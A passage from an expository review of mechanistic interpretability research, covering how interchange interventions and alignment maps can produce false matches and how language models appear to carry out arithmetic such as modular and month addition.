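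Some evidence favours linear maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of linear maps rose along with the model's accuracy, while the most powerful maps scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task. Linearity also doesn't rule out matches through spurious pathways, which *Parasite Features* (2026) examines.

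In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. If causal variables generally have linear representations, researchers lose little by using linear maps. But most searches had used linear maps, which can't find non-linear representations, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they are absent.

Sutter and colleagues recommend that researchers use linear maps when they have independent reasons to think a variable is linear, and otherwise report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map.

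### Control and generalisation

Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could also see the theorem as good news. Researchers usually welcome results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have some matching internal structure. Sutter and colleagues' proof also contains a method for controlling a network, which is what an explanation should provide on Woodward's view. The control is modular because we can set one variable without changing the others.

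The adding network shows what is wrong with this defence. To intervene on S1, we had to know that the algorithm's answer was 14 and then find activations that produce 14. We would have learned just as much about the network by overwriting its output with 14. The intervention does control the output, but all the knowledge it relies on comes from the map.

Geiger and colleagues accept that some of these interventions may be too complicated for anyone to carry out, and that this might make us reluctant to call the result an explanation. As evidence, they cite the difficulty Sutter and colleagues had in finding the maps. A map was hard to find for the algorithm that copies its first object, but training found nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms in the equality task.

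Geiger and colleagues' better argument is about generalisation. To predict what a system will do with new inputs, or after more training, they prefer variables that are "native" to the way the system works. They think this may be a reason to favour linear maps in neural networks, though the right restriction could be different for brains. In experiments with language models, variables found with linear maps have helped to predict answers to unfamiliar versions of a task, which gives the argument some support.

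### A circuit that skips a step

The test case is M*, the two-part circuit from the section on implementation. D1 checks the first pair of objects, D2 computes the final answer, and neither part checks the second pair separately.

The translation into the usual algorithm sets B1 to D1, and sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and otherwise 0. This works because D1 is the result for the first pair and D2 is 1 exactly when the second pair's result agrees with it, so together they determine the second pair's result.

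Suppose the first pair is alike and the second is not. We want to change B1 to 0 and leave B2 unchanged. The algorithm then answers "same", as it would if neither pair were alike.

| Run | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Different |
| Overwrite D1 with 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Different |
| Set B1 to 0 and keep B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Same |

Overwriting D1 has no effect on the output, because nothing in M* reads D1. Swapping D1 over all combinations of inputs would give an IIA of 50%, the score of an unused neuron. The translated intervention also changes D2 and gives the predicted answer every time, so its IIA is 100%.

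A linear map would not produce this match. When the base and source differ only in D1, a swap along a rotated axis shifts D2 by the same amount whether D2 is 0 or 1. But the algorithm requires D2 to go from 0 to 1 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second, which no single shift can do. So in this example, restricting the map to rotations rules out the match that seems illegitimate.

Predictions based on the algorithm can also be wrong about what M* would do in new situations. If the component for B1 always output 0, a device built like the algorithm would give a wrong answer whenever the first pair was alike. But M* would make no mistakes if D1 failed in this way, so anyone who used the translation to plan for breakdowns would be misled.

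Whether M* can handle new kinds of object as well as the algorithm does depends on how they enter the system. If the device's sensors turn arrows into the same zeros and ones as the old shapes, it can, because M* and the algorithm have the same input-output list. But if a new component compares the arrows and outputs only whether they are alike, that output can replace B2 in the algorithm without changing the final step. M* has nothing that this output could replace, so D2 would need a new rule for combining it with the first pair.

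These cases support Geiger and colleagues' preference for native variables. They also suggest that "native" should mean that the variable still behaves as the algorithm predicts when a part breaks or somebody extends the system. This is easy to check in a circuit with two parts, but nobody has yet turned it into a general definition for large networks.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

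Even if we can't find the one correct algorithm for a network, we may be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for this, called Congruity, doesn't require anyone to write down the algorithm:

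1. Make variants of both networks by altering or removing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Measure how well a linear function can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat this n times with new variants, and let s be the number of times the answer is yes.

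The score is

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round contains two checks, one for each network. If both networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s/n and the score are both near 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers from each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The score therefore also reflects how similar two different algorithms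 are.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier work had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result is reliable, researchers could study how the 160-million-parameter Pythia model does this task and apply what they learn to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. But two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

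The method is itself affected by the two problems it is meant to ease. To make variants, we must already know which components are outside the circuit, and a different faithful circuit could lead to different variants. The similarity measure is linear, so it may treat two networks as different when they encode the same variables in different non-linear ways. Sun and Toneva also found that equivalence makes sense only at a fixed level of detail, and that definitions without one have absurd consequences.

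*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows that an algorithm that matches one description of a system also matches a description of the same system in new variables, as long as the change of variables is itself an exact transformation.

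## How an intervention can produce a false match, and how to detect it

Using only linear maps doesn't prevent false matches. A swap can put a network into a state that no input produces, and the network may then give the predicted output by a route it never uses on ordinary inputs.

### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

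- H1 = x
- H2 = 0
- H3 = x
- output = 2 × H2 + H3

H3 carries the number to the output. H1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. H2 is dormant, because it is 0 for every input but would change the output if it took another value.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. To swap along a direction v of length 1, we compute

new h = h(base) + [v · (h(source) − h(base))] v.

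The table shows the result for each neuron, and for the direction halfway between H1 and H2, which is (1, 1, 0) / √2.

| Direction | H1, H2, H3 after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Halfway between H1 and H2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Swapping H1 or H2 alone doesn't change the output. But for every pair of inputs, swapping along the direction halfway between H1 and H2 works as well as swapping H3, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. In this swap, H1 supplies the information about the source and H2 changes the output, even though no information passes from H1 to H2 in an ordinary run.

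### The same effect in GPT-2

Feedforward layers have many disconnected directions. Each feedforward layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. We can split any direction in such a layer into a connected and a disconnected part. If intervening on the connected part alone has little effect, the effect of intervening on the whole direction is probably an illusion like the one above.

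Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the position signal in the indirect-object task. They searched a feedforward layer that contributes little to the known circuit, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

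| Activations swapped | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

(Later layers can read every direction of the residual stream, so there the "connected part" is what the name mover heads read.)

In the feedforward layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. Swapping the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The residual stream is a safer place to search because everything that earlier layers have written at that token passes through it, so no earlier signal can bypass the swap.

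Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts, and intervening along them made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that editing a fact with the ROME method has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

### Illusion or discovery

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, DAS's developers Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the word "illusion". They point out that a direction the network really uses may also have a disconnected part, because inputs can change activations in ways that later layers ignore.

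Their example is H3 in the copying network, whose connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector produces only 20% of the full effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even H3 looks like an illusion by this test.

However, the 20% figure depends on the vector's length. If we stretch the connected part to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the halfway direction, because this network has only one connected direction. So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's axes can swap the roles of H3 and the halfway direction. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

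Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The swap in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they treat as a null result. They warn that a percentage reduction in preference can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the behaviour stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 starts with a strong preference for the right name, so halving it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, and that three with this much effect would together change the answer.

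The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS could then succeed by finding any direction that produces the source's answer, which wouldn't tell us much about how the model recalls facts.

Wu and colleagues are right that having a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction. The result for the whole feedforward layer is better evidence of an illusion. If that layer normally passed on the position signal, swapping all of its activations should have passed on the source's signal too.

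### Activations outside the normal range

The halfway swap sets H2 to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent and show that they are hard to avoid.

Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we copy the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps will produce points outside nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS, and found that each produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves.

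Divergence is harmless if it does not affect later computation. Setting H1 to 5 while H3 stays at 1 creates a state that no input produces, but the output does not depend on H1. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, raising it from 2 to 10 has no effect on them.

An intervention is harmful if it opens a hidden route to the predicted output, as the halfway swap does. It can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Suppose the copying network had a second output, ReLU(H2 − 1), which is 0 for every input. After the halfway swap, this output would be 1, and a researcher who checked only the first output would miss the change.

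Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. The halfway direction is good evidence that we can control the copying network, but poor evidence about how the network copies numbers. A divergence that doesn't change the final output may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by training the alignment map with a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In the Alpaca price-comparison experiment, the penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But some false matches can occur even when the altered activations are natural.

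### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes false matches that can use directions active in ordinary runs. Suppose an English language model is given an extra neuron whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is male and +1 when it is female. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can read the gender from the new neuron and write it into the verb direction. Swaps will then make it appear that the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

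Real models don't need the extra neuron because they already encode gender, for example to choose between "he" and "she". The researchers call a variable that links two causally unrelated directions in this way a parasite feature. A theorem gives three conditions under which a linear map can create one:

1. **Steering.** There is a direction s along which the output takes one form when the activations' reading is above a threshold a, and the other form when it is below −a.
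2. **Discrimination.** There is a direction d along which readings are above b for inputs with some property, and below −b for inputs without it.
3. **Separation.** The directions d and s are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + a) / 2b.

In the third condition, "gap" is the smallest distance between the size of any activation's reading along s and the threshold a. "Spread" is the largest difference between readings along d within one group, and "max" is the size of the largest reading along s. If d and s are perpendicular, the false swap is

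new h = h(base) + [d · (h(source) − h(base))] (d + λs),

where λ is any number between the two sides of the inequality. The swap reads along d but also writes along s.

For example, suppose readings along d are between −2.1 and −1.9 for male subjects and between 1.9 and 2.1 for female ones. All the subjects are singular, with a reading of −3 along s, and the verb becomes plural when the reading along s exceeds 1. If we take b = 1.8, the left side of the inequality is 2 / 0.2 = 10 and the right side is 4 / 3.6, or about 1.1, so we can choose λ = 2. Swapping from a typical female subject into a typical male one changes the reading along d by 4 and the reading along s by 8, from −3 to 5, so the verb becomes plural. Swapping between two female subjects changes the reading along s by at most 0.4, so the verb stays singular.

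The theorem's proof relies on swaps within a group leaving the output unchanged, so the match with the algorithm is complete only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. In the gender example the network doesn't, and only the changes caused by swaps between groups match.

Ordinary DAS uses rotations, which can't amplify a difference this way. In the example, a rotation that gives both directions equal weight would move the reading along s only from −3 to −1, so the verb would stay singular. A second theorem shows that rotations can find parasites too, but under stricter conditions, including that b is larger than max + a.

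### Gender made to control verb number

The researchers tested the gender example in Pythia-1B. They trained maps so that the model would continue "The man next to the counter" with "are" after a swap from the same sentence with "woman" in place of "man". Each map was a rotation followed by a linear stretch of two of the rotated axes, so it was only slightly more flexible than the maps used in ordinary DAS.

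These maps had a strong effect on sentence pairs held out from training. Pure rotations had a weaker effect in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 8, and the best map that included a stretch multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, pure rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds by about 13. In English, gender doesn't determine a verb's number, so a competent model shouldn't have learned such a rule.

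A similar map made Llama-3.1-8B judge the sentiment of a sentence by its topic. The sentences described food or entertainment with two adjectives, such as "impressive and rewarding". Swapping only the topic made the intended label, "positive" or "negative", 37 times as probable relative to the other, even though the sentiment of the adjectives had not changed.

### A carry that addition hardly needs

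The carry in addition is a more worrying case than gender controlling verbs, because a model could plausibly use the carry. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but DAS with rotations could not locate the carry in the MIB benchmark.

With the stretch added, the search appeared to succeed. Swapping the "carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the best map, at layer 20, reliably produced such changes. The researchers then removed the two-dimensional subspace that this map used. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% (± 0.13 points) after removing random two-dimensional subspaces.

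About 45% of sums of random digits produce a carry. If the model represented the carry only in this subspace, removing the subspace should have caused far more errors. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace is enough to control the answer but that the model's addition hardly depends on it.

If the output stays the same after the subspace is removed, that doesn't quite prove that the model never uses it, because other components may compensate for the loss, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit. A stronger test would also check whether later components change their behaviour after the removal. Even if the model doesn't use this subspace, it may represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

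Another experiment avoids the problem of backup behaviour because it removes nothing. The researchers trained maps to use the same carry information to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. No sensible method of addition changes the total by 7 when the ones digits carry. Since the maps can link the carry to any of these changes, their success with a change of 10 is very weak evidence that the model itself links the carry to a change of 10.

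The researchers also plotted an "intervention landscape". They moved the activations for randomly chosen prompts to points across the map's two-dimensional space and coloured each point by the resulting change in output. For a real variable, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer didn't change, while the regions that added or subtracted 10 lay along the other diagonal. The swap therefore changes the answer by moving activations in a way that ordinary differences between prompts don't.

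The illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe are parasite features in which one direction is disconnected and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues' defence of disconnected parts doesn't apply to parasite features that link two unrelated concepts. A test for divergent activations may also miss them, because the model may normally reach the altered state from other inputs.

### Which check catches which error

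No single check rules out every false match.

| Check | Error it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace | The network hardly needs the subspace | A real role that backup components conceal |
| Plotting the landscape | The map links two unrelated directions | Problems in subspaces too large to plot |
| Testing an untrained network | The map finds a match without any learned algorithm | Parasites built from learned directions |
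| Planting a known algorithm | The method misses the right algorithm or accepts a wrong one | Problems that arise only in ordinary networks |
| Testing metrics on simulated systems | The metric gives a broken explanation a good score | Problems with the map from network to algorithm |
| Computing valid confidence intervals | The score is a product of chance or selective testing | A score that measures the wrong thing |

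### Untrained networks and planted algorithms

Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's feedforward layer with random matrices and searched for the position signal again. They found a direction with a stronger effect than before. A random layer can't have learned to pass on the position of a name, so finding such a direction in the trained layer is poor evidence that the trained layer learned to do this.

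A low score on a random network is less informative, because the gender parasite could pass this control too. It depends on directions for gender and number that the model learned in training.

Researchers can test a method more directly on a network whose algorithm was planted, because they know the right answer. The compiler Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Tracr's networks don't look much like trained ones, so InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, uses a variant of interchange intervention training to train transformers to follow known circuits.

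*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) used Tracr to find out how many interventions it takes to expose a wrong explanation. The transformers output the rank of each number in a list of 2 to 15 numbers. The wrong explanation matched the right one except when the first number was the smallest, when it gave that number the highest rank instead of the lowest.

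In a list of ℓ numbers, the first has a 1 in ℓ chance of being the smallest. Detecting the error with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions, so the number needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the transformer.

### Metrics tested on broken explanations

The metric itself can produce a false match. Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 processor from Jonas and Kording's experiment. For each system, they also wrote explanations with deliberate errors. A good metric should give an error near zero for the correct explanation and a clearly higher error for the incorrect ones.

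They then designed six pairs of valid and invalid explanations that differ subtly. For example, the invalid explanation may ignore a variable that affects the result. IIA detected only two of the six errors. It compares only outputs, and it doesn't test variables that the explanation leaves out.

The paper's own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six errors. It averages the distance between the values the explanation predicts and those in the real system, over many interventions on one or more variables at once. It also sets the variables the explanation ignores to random values, which should make no difference if they are irrelevant. Without this step, it detected only four of the errors. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough.

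Setting ignored variables to random values can also make a good explanation score worse. In the copying network, the explanation that H3 carries the number to the output is correct for every input. But random values of H2 would change the output, so the metric would show an error. Méloux and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their six cases, where the random values pushed the system into states it can't normally reach and raised the error of the valid explanation. The problem could be worse in a language model, where an explanation of one variable leaves out almost all the activations.

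The metric also takes the alignment map as given. In the benchmark, the researchers wrote each map by hand, so the results don't show how well the metric would detect a false match made by a learned map.

### How certain a score is

Even a suitable metric is only an estimate from a limited number of interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for such estimates. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n chosen in advance, a standard bound is

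margin of error = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true average. With δ = 5%, 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

This bound is not valid if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, since every check is another chance to get a good score by luck. Asiaee corrects for this by dividing the risk δ among all possible checks, with 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth check, so the total is at most δ however long the experiment runs. Likewise, a researcher who picks the best of K candidate circuits can allow each one a risk of only δ/K.

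Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep this from biasing the average, they weight each result by the intervention's probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one.

Asiaee also used intervals that shrink faster when the scores vary little. In tests on a network that recognises handwritten digits, these reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30. One simplified version of the network kept 256 of 512 hidden neurons. When each of these had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to establish that the true figure was at least 90%. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. Researchers who report a score therefore need to state which interventions it averages over.

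For the indirect-object task, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's performance returned. Each set recovered an average of 96% to 97%. For a set of three name movers, 110 prompt pairs were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90%. But the name movers' restored activations already contain the name they copied, so this result, though precise and valid, doesn't explain how the model chose that name.

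## Networks that follow an algorithm only in part

A narrow confidence interval can show that an algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is very close to 70%, but not whether the algorithm is mostly right or could be a completely misleading account of the network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this question in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

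There are at least three ways a network can appear to follow an algorithm only in part. It may follow the algorithm on every input but imprecisely, so any swap can fail. It may follow a different algorithm that often makes the same predictions. Or it may follow the algorithm exactly on some inputs and do something else on the rest.

Even in the third case, the score differs from the share of inputs that the algorithm explains. If the algorithm holds for a fraction f of the inputs, and a swap succeeds only when the base and the source both belong to that fraction, then IIA is f². A score of 70% then means that the algorithm holds for about 84% of inputs. If the other swaps succeed half the time by chance, as they can when the answer is yes or no, IIA is f² + (1 − f²) / 2, and a score of 70% means that the algorithm holds for only about 63% of inputs.

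To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to find out which swaps fail. Arithmetic is a good place to start because people know several ways to add and can compare each one with a network.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs during training and eventually got nearly all the others right too. According to their analysis, it works like this:

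1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, called the frequency.
2. Add the angles of the two points, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

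One frequency isn't enough to separate the correct answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct one totals 5.

Few explanations of a trained network fit as well as this one. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's outputs, its performance fell to chance. Removing everything else slightly improved its predictions. When they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with formulas that each use a single frequency, the network's loss rose by only 3%.

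The same network followed the algorithm only in part for much of its training. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the pairs it saw. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the circular mechanism for those pairs, but still failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only later, as it lost what it had memorised. It got the training pairs right throughout, so a list of its answers to them would not reveal the change from memorisation to an algorithm.

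### One algorithm or several

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and argued that some networks use another one. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention weights. The first seemed to use the Clock. The second seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles, a method they called the Pizza because the average lies inside the circle. The average points halfway between the two angles, and it is shorter the further apart they are. The two methods therefore give an answer c different scores:

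- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The second network was right 32.8% of the time with only one of its circles, but 91.4% of the time with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. An algorithm that works on only some inputs can therefore be one of several copies in a network that make up for each other's errors.

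The same experiment shows that a wrong algorithm can fit a network's outputs fairly well. On a single circle, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the second network's outputs, while the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99%. Without the Pizza result, the Clock formula might have passed for a good but noisy fit.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed that there are two algorithms. They studied trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to each group formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, rather than the circle that adding angles would produce. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

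*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the networks have in common more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows that a few remainders can determine a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies single it out.

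At this abstract level, everyone agrees that the networks combine several circles. But the two teams disagree about how the same trained networks combine two points on one circle. The disc is good evidence against the Clock at that step. However, Zhong and colleagues also found that the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in one network and much less in the other, so the two networks differ in some details.

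A network can also seem to lack a neat algorithm because researchers describe it in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this happened with networks that learned modular multiplication. They seemed to need every frequency at once, and so to use a much messier method, because researchers used the frequencies suited to addition. We can turn multiplication into addition by writing each nonzero number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With frequencies suited to these exponents, only a few matter, and the network adds the exponents on circles.

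### A bag of heuristics

Unlike networks trained only on modular addition, language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with much else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models don't learn an algorithm for arithmetic. The researchers studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found the circuit for each of the four basic operations, then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers.

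Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such pattern. Each pattern fits many answers, but several together may fit only one. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

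To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues turned off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Turning off the neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than turning off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. Individual rules therefore affect accuracy, but when one is missing, others that apply to the same problem can partly make up for it.

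Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. The mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of rules. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion about nearly the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they call this structure a generalised helix. Only nine quantities are needed to describe it, namely *a* itself and a sine and a cosine for each circle.

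Researchers used activation patching on sums a + b of numbers below 100 to test whether GPT-J represents each number as a helix. Restoring the original activations for a raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial that also had nine terms. The researchers propose that attention heads then bring the helices for a and b to the last token, feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

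Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step in this account, the computation that turns the two helices into one. They think it uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. Their formulas for individual neurons preserved only about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model uses two parallel paths for sums such as 36 + 59. One estimates the total, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the first path narrows the total to the nineties and the second gives a final 5, the answer must be 95.

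These accounts of language models agree more than their titles suggest. A neuron for even numbers responds to a position on the circle of period 2, and one for results ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the circle of period 10. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 responds to a segment of the line. Haiku's rough path also resembles the line, and its exact path resembles the circle of period 10. None of these methods needs a separate variable for the carry, which may be why researchers have had trouble finding one in Llama-3.1-8B.

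The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts conflict about whether the model has a variable for the sum. On the helix account, the model computes a + b and then uses the result to choose an answer. On the heuristics account, many neurons support the answer separately, without needing a common representation of the sum. We can test this by copying the supposed representation of the sum into a different task and checking whether the model uses it there.

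### Fourteen months become February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B, with questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14, and then turn 14 into February. Its vectors for the months lie in a circle, but it doesn't seem to find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

Just before the feedforward network in layer 18, distributed alignment search (DAS) located both the month and the number of months to add, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95%. Just after it, IIA for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the answer became easy to locate. The same happened in questions about weekdays and hours and in ordinary sums. This change takes place at the last token, where a circle representing the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22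 to 25, too late to have been used for the addition.

Feucht and colleagues then copied activations between tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should make the model answer "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum should make the model answer 14. This worked over 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds digit because calculations with months never require one.

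These scores are middling too, but the successes would be hard to explain without a shared variable for the sum. The swaps produced different numbers for 9 and 21, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, since both lead to September. The variable also helps explain mistakes. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swaps into a sum still produced the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly and made its error when converting the total into a month.

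The helix account is right that the model computes a sum. But at layer 18 the addition depends on just 28 neurons, in separate clusters for different periods. Considered individually, these neurons look rather like a small bag of heuristics, and their combined effect is the sum. The evidence from writing a new sum directly onto the circles is weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to make the signal ten times its usual size to change the model's answers, which puts the activations well outside their normal range.

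### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

In these studies, researchers worked out from experience where an algorithm held. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the search into a procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap isn't just an ordinary mistake.
2. Choose a variable and find the best location for it, for example with DAS.
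3. Draw a graph with one point for each input. For every pair of inputs, swap the variable in both directions, and connect the two points if both swaps give the predicted output.
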